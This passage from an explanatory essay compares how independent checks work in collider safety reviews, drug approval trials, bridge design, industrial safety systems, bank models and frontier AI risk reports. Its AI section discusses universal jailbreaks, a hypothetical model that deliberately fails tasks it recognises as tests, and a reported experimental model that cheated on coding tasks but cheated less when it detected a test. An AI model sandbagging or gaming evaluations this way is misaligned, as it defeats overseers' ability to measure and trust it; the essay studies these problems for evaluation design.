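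New data also supported the physicists' reasoning. By 2008 RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and the results supported treating iron as a fair substitute for gold. They also fitted a model in which collisions produce particles at more than a trillion degrees, where a strangelet would be about as likely to form as an ice cube in a furnace. Ellis and colleagues planned to test the same model on the LHC's first thousand collisions of lead nuclei. This was replication with new data, though RHIC's data came only after the collider had started running.

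Physicists answered later critics in detail. In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga described a slowly evaporating black hole that he thought Giddings and Mangano had not excluded. They replied within weeks that his scenario was inconsistent. The chaos theorist Otto Rössler argued that black holes never evaporate. Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, responded that Rössler had misunderstood general relativity.

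Ord and colleagues still wanted an argument that disaster would be unlikely even if the safety case were seriously flawed. If the public would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case has a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. The layered case supplies part of that argument, because a mistake about white dwarfs would not stop black holes from evaporating, but nobody quantified how much this reduces the risk.

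### Separate arguments instead of repeated calculation

Neither the Brookhaven review nor the 2008 CERN papers cite an agreed limit on the risk or a written rule requiring a safety review. Laboratory managers commissioned reviews in response to new machines or public concern, and they chose the authors. Physicists then added new arguments more often than they repeated old calculations.

For this problem, physicists were mostly right to review the reasoning rather than re-run the calculations. Outsiders found the misread probabilities, the loophole for short-lived strangelets and the bias in using our own survival as evidence by questioning the reasoning. A re-run would have missed all of these, though it would have caught the wrong figure for gravity, which did no harm. The main weakness was that the laboratories chose the reviewers, while some of the most useful criticism came from people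 they had not chosen.

The CERN panel warned in 2008 that the white-dwarf argument "would need further work" for much more powerful colliders. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) took up that work for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They used an improved method to recalculate how many black holes it would make and how many the Earth would trap, and they considered cosmic sources that earlier studies had left out. They ruled out stable charged black holes. Like the earlier reviews, the study extends the astrophysical argument to a new machine. It was published eight years after the LHC's first beam, and nobody has yet built the proposed collider.

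## Why drug regulators asked for two trials and now often accept one

Collider physicists could not test a dangerous experiment without putting the Earth at risk, but a drug company can repeat its experiment on new patients. For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expected companies to do so.

A pivotal trial is one a company relies on to show that its drug works. Typically, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, and try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who is taking which. The trial is positive if patients on the drug do better by more than luck would easily explain.

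### What the law requires

Since Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, a company has had to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works, meaning "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Steinbrook (2026), of the consumer group Public Citizen, writes that the FDA generally read this as requiring at least two successful trials. The plural "investigations" supports that reading. In 1997 Congress let the FDA accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence".

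The FDA used this freedom more and more. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* found that the share of approvals resting on a single pivotal trial rose from 19 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent over three periods between 1995 and 2017. Counts for later years are higher. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* reports 57 percent of new drugs in 2020, *Review of Evidence Supporting 2022 US Food and Drug Administration Drug Approvals* reports 65 percent in 2022, and *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports 69 percent in 2024.

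These counts use different methods and don't fit together perfectly. Kaplan found that 59 percent of the drugs approved in 2016 had three or more trials, which is hard to reconcile with the 47 percent that had only one in 2015–2017. The decline since 2016 may therefore be less steep than Kaplan's figures suggest. But in every count from 2020 onward, most new drugs reached the market on one trial, well before anyone at the FDA announced a change of policy.

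### One in 1,600

The FDA commonly sets the threshold for a positive trial so that a drug with no effect would pass by luck 2.5 percent of the time. If a company runs two separate trials of such a drug, the chance that both are positive is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or one in 1,600.

This holds only if the company runs exactly two. A company that ran ten trials of a useless drug would get at least two positive ones with probability

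1 − 0.975¹⁰ − 10 × 0.025 × 0.975⁹ ≈ 0.025

That is the same 2.5 percent as for a single trial. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* cites a legal analysis that found no US rule on what fraction of trials must succeed, so in theory a company could keep running trials until two succeeded. The protection depends on the FDA seeing the failed trials and giving them weight.

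A single trial can match two trials' one in 1,600 chance of a false positive if the FDA sets a stricter significance threshold for it. The two approaches then protect equally well against chance, but not against bias. Suppose a useless antidepressant causes a dry mouth, so patients guess that they are taking it and report feeling better. Adding patients reduces the random error but not this bias, so a larger trial measures the wrong effect more precisely.

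Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a trial's design has a flaw that makes a useless drug look effective. One large trial with the stricter bar then gives a false positive about 2.1 percent of the time. Two trials of identical design share the flaw, so the chance that both give a false positive is also about 2.1 percent. If the designs differ and their flaws are independent, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent. In this example, nearly all the benefit of the second trial comes from designing it differently.

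Even an identical second trial, if run by different hospitals and staff, can catch mistakes in how the first was carried out, such as a hospital letting patients find out what they were taking. But the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) acknowledges the weakness of exact copies. One of its examples of a better pair is two trials of a diabetes drug, one in patients treated only with diet and exercise and the other in patients already taking two or three other medicines.

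### The new default

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in a medical journal that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept the arithmetic behind requiring two trials but say it assumes that companies are testing inert substances, whereas modern developers usually know how a drug is supposed to act and can check whether it does so in the body. They also argue that several badly designed trials can all mislead, and that reviewers will examine a trial better when it is the only one.

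Cost was another reason. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a pivotal trial. *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials* (Moore, Heyward and colleagues, 2020) puts the median at $48 million for drugs approved between 2015 and 2017.

The value of a second trial depends on what share of the drugs entering trials work. The table assumes that a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, that each trial costs $50 million, and that companies run a second trial only if the first succeeds. It accounts for errors due to chance but not for bias.

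| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those passing one trial | Among those passing two | Spending on second trials per useless drug stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% | about $260 million |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% | about $1.9 billion |
| 80% | 0.7% | 0.02% | about $7.4 billion |

Requiring a second trial also keeps out a tenth of the working drugs that passed the first, at least until someone tries again. So Prasad and Makary are right that better biology makes the second trial less valuable. But they don't estimate which row of the table applies to the FDA, and the answer surely varies by disease.

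Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. It later improved survival enough to show up in national cancer statistics. Imatinib would have passed under almost any rule. Drugs are harder to judge when their effects are modest, or when a convincing mechanism turns out not to help patients. In 1989 a trial in heart attack survivors found that encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, increased deaths.

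Prasad and Makary's argument about bad design also doesn't show that one good trial is as reliable as two. Several trials with the same weak comparison group will share the resulting error, but the remedy is a second trial with a different design, or a better first one.

The FDA may still ask for a second trial if a drug acts in a vague or non-specific way, if the outcome is short-term, changeable or only a stand-in for what patients care about, or if the first trial has some weakness.

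### Objections, and what happened next

Former officials complained about how the FDA made the decision at least as much as about the decision itself. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, who asked what data the decision was based on and whether the agency had consulted anyone else. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the other factors that Prasad and Makary listed were reasonable and noted that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial, but he thought a short article left too much unexplained. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer work for years, told the Wall Street Journal that the shift and how it became public were among his reasons for leaving the agency.

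Harpreet Singh, a former director of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, raised a more substantive objection in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. For common conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol, Singh said, even one large, well-run trial may not show all the benefits and risks. Singh also doubted that companies would gain much, since the FDA had recently gone back on earlier agreements and a company with one trial has no second trial to rely on.

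The one-trial default also raised a legal problem, because federal rules require the FDA to publish important policy changes as draft guidance and invite comments. Oyster, Weinman and Bushman (2026), in *FDA’s Departure from conventional policymaking procedures*, argue that the default was plainly such a change and that a journal article was the wrong way to make it.

Prasad left at the end of April, and Makary resigned on 12 May, according to Drug Topics' *Makary Resigns as FDA Commissioner After 13 Months Via Screenshot* (2026). The policy outlasted them, and in June the FDA issued the draft guidance critics had asked for. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) reported that in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, disavowed some of Makary's informal policies in an unreleased letter to a member of Congress. Comments on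 the June draft were open until 22 September. By early December the FDA had apparently not issued a final version, and it was about to change acting commissioners again.

The draft is more careful than the article. It never calls one trial the "default", and it offers two main routes. In the first, an ordinary positive trial needs strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other controlled trials, either of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. In the second, the company has only early-phase evidence to add, so the trial must be "highly persuasive": large enough, run at many sites, measuring something like death or irreversible harm, and with consistent results across outcomes and patient groups. Prasad and Makary listed knowledge of how a drug works, and even animal studies, as possible confirmation. The draft allows evidence about mechanism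 alone mostly as a concession for serious or rare diseases.

The draft also warns that the FDA's usual 2.5 percent bar may be too lax for a single trial when there was little prior reason to think the drug would work (the first row of the table). In other circumstances, the FDA may accept a weaker result. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that FDA staff may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify leaving it out. This change may matter more than any of the criteria, because a reviewer who is short of time will probably accept one trial rather than justify asking for another.

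### When the second trial disagrees

Nobody knows how often a second trial would contradict the first, mainly because companies often don't run a comparable one after approval. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* started with 90 uses of new drugs that the FDA had approved on indirect measures such as blood tests. Only 34 had trials that met the study's criteria, which required at least one published postapproval controlled trial.

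Antidepressants give the best indication. The FDA approved 12 of them even though about half of the trials that companies submitted for them between 1987 and 2004 were negative. A trial can easily miss a modest effect, so a negative result doesn't prove that a drug is useless. A useless drug would succeed by luck in only one trial in 40, so a success rate of about half suggests that the drugs had some effect, unless many of the trials shared a bias in the drugs' favor. Still, one positive antidepressant trial was not enough to be confident that the next would be positive too.

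Cancer and rare-disease companies mostly had the one-trial option already, so the new policy matters more for other fields. An analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive expected it to help companies in areas including psychiatry, where trials of the same drug often disagree.

Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how a second trial can cast doubt on a positive result. Biogen ran two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. It then analysed fuller data and found that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, the high dose made no difference. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, the FDA would have had one positive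 trial, a plausible mechanism and a measurable effect on the brain. Under the June draft, reviewers might well have found EMERGE less than "highly persuasive", but they would have had no direct evidence that the result was fragile.

### Repeating the analysis

Recomputing the results of EMERGE could have found mistakes in the calculations, which drug companies and the FDA work hard to find, but no amount of recomputing could have revealed what happened in ENGAGE.

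The company checks its own analysis first, usually by double programming. Two programmers separately write code for the same analysis, using the same data and analysis plan, and then compare their results. This is an industry habit rather than a legal requirement. It catches mistakes by either programmer but not flaws in the plan, such as leaving out patients who quit the trial, because both programmers follow the same plan.

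The company then sends the FDA data on each patient in a standard electronic format. FDA statisticians can recompute the main result and try other reasonable methods, such as assuming that patients who dropped out did badly. The June draft asks companies to specify the main analysis in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and to plan tests of whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions about missing data. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied on companies' own analyses, but in 2022 it began a pilot to test whether examining patient-level data would improve its decisions.

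Reviewers sometimes need to check the original records as well as the dataset. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical reviewer, read patients' case files from RECORD, a trial of whether the diabetes drug rosiglitazone harmed the heart. Marciniak found cases that the trial's staff seemed to have handled in the drug's favour. Reanalysing the dataset would not have revealed this, because it already contained the staff's decisions. The FDA called for a new review of the cases, and researchers at Duke University got results close to the original ones. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

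*Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues, 2014) found 37 published reanalyses, 13 of which (35 percent) reached a different conclusion from the original about which patients doctors should treat. Nine of the 13 concluded that doctors should treat more patients. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent teams; the rest shared at least one author with the original paper. The 35 percent is a poor guide to how many trials contain errors, since people seldom publish a reanalysis that changes nothing, and many of these teams used a different statistical method or defined the outcome differently.

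A year later, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) published *Restoring Study 329*, one of the best-known independent reanalyses. It re-examined a trial that a 2001 paper had used to present the antidepressant paroxetine as safe and effective for adolescents. Using the outcomes in the trial's original plan, they found that the drug did no better than a placebo. They also read about a third of the patients' case files and found more harm, including suicidal behaviour, than the 2001 paper had reported.

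Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem of selective publication by choosing the trials before reanalyzing them. In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals with a full data sharing policy*, they tried to re-run the main analyses of 37 trials from two journals that required authors to share their data. They obtained usable data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two of the other three contained errors that left the conclusions much the same, and the third didn't describe its methods well enough for anyone to repeat them. This is reassuring for the 17, but the other 20 went unchecked, and authors who expect their work to hold up may be more willing to share their data.

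## Engineering rules that match independence to consequences

NRC staff decide case by case whether to recalculate a reactor analysis, and FDA reviewers have similar discretion over whether to require a second trial. In some other fields, a written rule sets in advance how independent the checker must be, so the choice can't depend on whether the result looks reassuring.

### Highway bridges

Around 1970, four bridges failed during construction: over the Yarra in Melbourne, at Milford Haven in Wales, at Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria. After an inquiry, the British government changed how it approved bridges. Its engineers would still examine the criteria and methods behind a design, but they would no longer check the calculations. Instead, designers would have to supply a certificate that someone independent had checked them.

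CG 300 keeps the same division of labour. It is a standard from Standards for Highways, which publishes the technical rules for the UK's motorways and trunk roads. The February 2025 version, which National Highways had replaced by April 2026, puts every structure in one of four categories.

| Category | Typical structures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single span under 5 m | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
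| 1 | Single span of 5 to 20 m, not too skewed | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
| 2 | Anything that fits no other category | A separate team, possibly in the same organisation |
| 3 | Span over 50 m, moving or suspension bridge, unconventional design | A team from a separate organisation |

The designer proposes the category, and an approval authority acting for the road's owner has to agree. The authority can move the structure up or down after considering its complexity, its lifetime cost and the consequences of a failure. If a small bridge later needs an exception from the design standards, the authority reviews the category again and typically moves the bridge to category 2, even if nobody suspects a mistake.

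In a category 3 check, the designer and an outside checker sign an "approval in principle" before detailed design starts, which records the loads, standards and methods of analysis they will use. The checker then builds a separate analytical model and can use a different method from the designer's. The checker doesn't see the original calculations, because the two sides may not exchange calculation sheets, a rule that isn't confined to category 3. The checker must also vouch for any software used in the check and confirm that the designer has carried the calculated results correctly into the drawings.

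Take a simple beam with a span L of 60 metres that carries a load w of 50 kilonewtons on every metre, or about five tonnes. The greatest bending moment, which largely determines how strong the beam has to be, is

wL²/8 = 50 × 60² / 8 = 22,500 kilonewton-metres

If the designer mistakenly enters 50 metres, the answer is 15,625, about 31 percent too low. The checker gets 22,500, and the two have to find out why their answers differ. But if the approval in principle understates the load by a fifth, both get 18,000 and the check appears to succeed. The checker could have objected to the load before signing, and must report anything in the agreed document that needs changing, but that part of the check is only a review.

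The separation is also incomplete, because designer and checker may consult each other as they work to make sure their results are comparable. This clears up misunderstandings easily, but a checker who knows the designer's answer may drift towards it, just as an evaluator may drift towards a developer's estimate.

If the designer and checker can't resolve a disagreement, they must tell the authority immediately, and the authority settles it. Construction can't begin until the authority has accepted the certificates. Who pays the checker depends on the contract for the scheme. The designer proposes the checking firm, and the authority judges it on experience and competence. Those are sensible criteria, but they wouldn't stop a designer from returning to a firm that rarely makes trouble. (At Diablo Canyon, the NRC considered the engineers' independence as well as their competence.)

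A careless category 3 check is hard to catch because the authority will not review the calculations even if the designer sends them. The authority relies instead on signatures from the checking team's leader and from a senior representative of the firm, who remain responsible for the check after the authority accepts it.

### Electronic safety systems

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as a sensor and controller that shut a valve before a tank bursts. It grades each safety function by how reliable it must be, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. The table gives the usual limits for functions that are seldom needed, and the assessor's minimum independence as set out in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

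| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Who must assess it |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | An independent person, or preferably department |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | An independent department, or preferably organisation |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | An independent organisation |

This scale applies to designing and building the system. A companion scale covers the earlier hazard analysis and the later operation of the plant, and sets the assessor's independence according to how badly a failure could hurt people.

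"Independent organisation" is a weaker requirement than category 3, although the two sound alike. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces advice from the IEC, which issues the standard, that a company's own unit can qualify if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small company may need to hire an outsider even to find an independent person.

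The assessment is also much shallower than a bridge check. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text by Lundteigen, describes assessors who spot-check the main documents and interview staff. Typically, one or two people prepare for a few days, then visit for a day or two. One item on a sample checklist is whether anyone has calculated how quickly the system must respond to various hazards. An assessor could tick that box without finding out whether the calculation was right. A good assessor would presumably ask to see it, but even a SIL 4 assessor from another company may redo far less of the work than a bridge engineer checking a colleague's category 2 design.

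Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) describes the purpose of the scale as protection against "self-confirmation bias" as well as technical error. More independence still helps with that bias, but it doesn't make the assessor check more.

The level comes from a risk analysis by the company that will run the plant, or by its contractors. In one of Lundteigen's examples, an accident would be expected once in 833 years with the existing protection, and the company will accept one in 10,000 years. A new safety function therefore has to fail less than about 8 percent of the time (833/10,000), which puts it at SIL 1. The designers choose one that fails 5 percent of the time, which raises the expected interval between accidents to about 16,700 years.

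Suppose the company has underestimated the accident rate tenfold. The new function should fail less than 0.8 percent of the time, which is SIL 2, and a separate department should preferably assess it. The mistake makes the plant less safe and also lowers the independence required of the person who might find it.

Assessors do examine the risk analysis, but the assessments that would catch such an error early are optional. Companies must do only one assessment before operation, and it comes just before start-up, when redesign is expensive. Intertek, which sells these assessments, reports that many companies also discover late that their assessor isn't independent enough, sometimes because the assessor has been working inside the project team.

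Once a system is in operation, operators have to record failures, use them to recalculate the reliability of each safety function at regular intervals, and hold further assessments, for example every five years. This replicates the earlier calculations with new data and can expose an optimistic failure rate that every assessor accepted.

The plant's owner normally arranges and pays for the assessment. The assessor's report lists the problems and who has to deal with each one. Yokogawa stresses that the owner keeps final responsibility even after delegating the work, so the owner probably has the last word in a dispute unless a regulator or a contract requires the assessor's approval. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a new edition of the standard is expected in early 2027, and the 2010 edition applies until then.

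### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default. In 2011 US regulators advised that the people who validate a model should generally have no part in building it and no stake in whether it passes. In April 2026 the three main bank regulators jointly replaced that advice with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew other documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

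The depth of validation now depends mainly on a model's "materiality", which combines how much the bank's decisions rely on the model's output with what the model is for. A model that sets the bank's reserves against losses on a large loan portfolio would need thorough validation. For a model the bank judges immaterial, it may only need to keep the model on a list and watch for changes in how people use it.

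Bank regulators ask for "effective challenge" from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. They don't set out a scale of independence like the ones for bridges and safety systems. They say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk department.

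A colleague who rebuilds a model from scratch will probably find more errors than an outsider who spends three days with a checklist. But it is hard for anyone outside the bank to test whether that colleague is "independent enough", and easy to see whether two engineers work for the same firm.

The bank decides how material the model is, pays the validators and settles any dispute between them and the developers. If validators lack the standing to insist on a change, under the guidance they have nobody outside the bank to appeal to. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. A bank can use the model before validation if it limits or closely monitors the use, but this exception is for urgent business needs, when the pressure to approve the model is greatest.

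Banks don't have to follow this guidance. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing.

Bankers have one big advantage over bridge engineers because they can soon check many of their predictions against what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so chance alone would rarely produce more than about 230 defaults. If 260 people default, either the model is wrong or something like a recession has hit many of them at once, and the validators have to work out which.

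The Federal Reserve and the other regulators also advise banks to look for assumptions, data and methods that several models share. The highway categories and the SIL scale measure where the checker works, not the shared errors that this overlap can cause.

### Whether the checks catch errors

Good figures on how many mistakes these checks catch are hard to find. Collapses are a poor guide because they reveal only the errors that checkers missed. When a checker finds a mistake, the designer corrects it and the public rarely hears about it. Highway checkers must report to the authority when they think a design needs changing. Someone could count those reports, but the count would not show how many errors remained.

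Individual failures do show how a check can go wrong. In March 2018 a footbridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto a busy road and killed six people. US accident investigators found that the designers had miscalculated both the load on a critical joint and its strength. A separate company had reviewed the design, as in category 3, and missed the errors. Its review covered too little, analysing the finished bridge but not the stages of construction.

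The British rules cover construction separately, which is unsurprising given the failures around 1970. Temporary works that could affect the public go into category 2 or 3 unless the authority agrees that the risk is minor.

Critics of fixed rules usually say that they turn checking into box-ticking. The risk seems highest where the checker mainly produces a completed form. Standards for Highways says, in effect, that its procedures impose discipline and should make errors less likely, which is plausible but isn't a measurement. The better defence is that a category 3 checker has to produce a separate set of calculations. Inventing a second analysis of a suspension bridge that agrees with the first would be much harder than ticking a list without doing the checks.

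Critics can also object that designers have a reason to choose too low a category, because an outside check costs money and takes time. In the earlier beta-factor example, a joint flaw would become about ten times as likely if moving the second calculation in-house raised the share of common flaws from 5 to 50 percent.

For bridges, the rules limit this problem fairly well. Someone other than the designer has to agree to the category, and a structure that fits none of the descriptions goes into category 2 rather than category 0. Many of the criteria are measurements, such as whether a span is longer than 50 metres, which engineers can't dispute the way they can dispute whether a design is "unconventional". A designer might shorten a span to 49 metres to avoid the outside check, but the authority can still put the bridge in category 3.

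## Which parts of a frontier-model risk estimate can be reproduced

A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk combines several kinds of evidence, and an outsider can recompute some of them but only argue about others. A bridge checker, by contrast, can redo the whole calculation because the designer has written down the span, the loads and the methods.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to the risk of an attack with a known chemical or biological weapon was "very low but not negligible". This final judgement rests on four claims. An attacker without expertise would need weeks or months of help (the route to harm). Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, might be able to provide it (ability). Classifiers, which read questions and answers and block dangerous ones, usually prevent this (safeguards). Only certain users can reach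 the model without the classifiers (exposure).

| Link | Checks available | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | Review; recalculation; new data on parts of it | The full threat model, including redacted parts |
| Ability | All four | The model without safeguards, the tasks, the transcripts |
| Safeguards | All four | The filters in current use, past attacks, skilled attackers |
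| Exposure | All four | Traffic records and every way of reaching the model |
| Final judgement | Review; recalculation if the links have numbers | Everything above, and a definition of "very low" |

### The route to harm

Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over a long period, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. It worries less about jailbreaks that work only briefly. But it says it can't be confident about this, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

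Experts also disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by practice rather than from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely on it too much. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. By contrast, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Few people with the skills seem to want to use them this way, but that doesn't show how many people without them would attack if they had them.

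An outsider can recalculate this link by building a separate threat model. Nobody can test the whole route, but researchers can collect new data on parts of it, for example by watching novices attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty.

### Automated tests of ability

Automated tests are the easiest evidence to reproduce, but the score depends on how the tester runs them. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model works through the steps of obtaining a dangerous virus, and a score of 0.8 counts as a warning. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912, and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic released with weaker safeguards, scored 0.635. For both scores, a success means that at least one of five attempts worked.

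If p is the chance that a single attempt works, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. Sonnet 4's five-attempt score implies p ≈ 0.18, so with ten attempts it would score 1 − 0.365², or about 0.87, which is over the limit. With three attempts, Opus 4.6 would score about 0.77 and pass. These figures assume, as with the attacker who tried twenty times, that every part of the test is equally hard. Anyone re-running the test has to use the same number of attempts, and a reviewer should ask why it is five, since an attacker can keep trying.

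Chance also affects the scores. On a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the generally more capable Opus 4.6, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, higher than Sonnet 4 and just under the same limit. Anthropic reported the higher scores in both cases, which is the cautious choice.

Developers and outsiders can get very different scores for what looks like the same model. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath. In April 2025 the research group Epoch AI tested the released version and got about 10 percent. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have let its model compute for longer, and the set of problems had changed. Both scores could be right, but only OpenAI's would have exceeded a limit of 20 percent. Government AI institutes from several countries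 ran joint tests in 2024 and 2025, partly to learn how testing methods affect results, and found that small differences in method could change the scores.

Even a careful tester's estimate can be very uncertain. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025 it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a developer had set a limit of eight hours, the central estimate would have been below the limit, but the top of the interval would have been more than twice the limit.

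When two testers get different scores for a dangerous ability, averaging them is usually a mistake. Collman, Rogero and Brewer stress in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or further training may bring out more. So if the developer gets 6 percent and an outsider gets 13 percent by prompting better, the outsider's result is the one to use. If the outsider gets 3 percent, the developer's result still stands, unless the scoring was wrong.

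Some tests are no longer informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register gains in ability. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, re-running the test only confirms that the model exceeds a level it was already known to exceed.

Outsiders also need unusual access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given outside testers early versions of models, with and without safeguards, and let several of them read the models' reasoning. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. Few organisations outside the big AI companies could repeat that training, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the work instead. The reviewers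 received records of the test runs over several weeks. Their comments led OpenAI to improve the final procedure, but nobody outside the company measured the result again.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, re-running the test will repeat the error. Suppose a model can solve 90 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, but detects that half of them are tests and fails those on purpose, so it scores 45 percent. An outsider who gives it the same tasks gives it the same clues, and will also get about 45 percent. Rewriting the scoring software won't help, because the model did fail those tasks.

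Anthropic has seen something similar with cheating. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August report, describes an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers trained to pursue high scores by any means. It often cheated on impossible coding tasks. When the researchers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated much less, and often reasoned that it had to avoid cheating to do well on the test. Before that training, the model cheated about as often either way. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the August report that models may notice they are being tested more often than the company believes.

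To find this kind of error, an outsider needs tasks that look like ordinary work, or access to the model's reasoning. Either method can fail, because the model can also recognise the new tasks as tests, and its written reasoning may omit things that affect its answer.

### Trials with people

A trial can measure how much a model helps someone, which a test of the model alone can't. Anthropic gave participants two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and another group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 ± 13 percent, and the control group scored 25 percent. The ratio of the two scores was 2.53, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8.

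With the controls at 25 percent, the limit corresponds to a score of 70 percent, or 2.8 times the controls' score. This falls within the Claude group's range of 50 to 76 percent, or 2.0 to 3.0 times the controls' score. The ratio depends just as much on how the controls perform. If they had scored 22 percent and the Claude group's results had stayed the same, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

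Anthropic doesn't define the ±13 in its table of results, and the chance that a second trial of the same size would exceed 70 percent depends heavily on what it means. If it is a 95 percent interval, the standard error is about 6.6 points. The second trial would have its own sampling error, so the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of 6.6 × √2, or about 9.4 points. The second trial would then exceed 70 percent about 23 percent of the time, even if both teams did everything right. If ±13 is the standard error, the chance is about 35 percent. If it is the standard deviation among, say, ten participants, the chance is about 11 percent. All three figures ignore chance variation among the controls.

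Anthropic gave Opus 4 its stronger safeguards regardless of this near miss, because it could no longer rule out the need for them. The trial mattered more for Sonnet 4, which kept the weaker safeguards. The Sonnet 4 group scored 42 ± 11 percent, and even 53 percent, the top of that range, would be only 2.1 times the controls' score. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain that result, though a flaw in the grading could still have distorted it.

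Outsiders can check a trial more or less thoroughly. They can recompute the averages from the score sheets (a re-run), have new graders mark the same plans (a recalculation), or repeat the trial with new participants (a replication). A recalculation requires permission to read plans for making biological weapons, which the developer can hardly publish.

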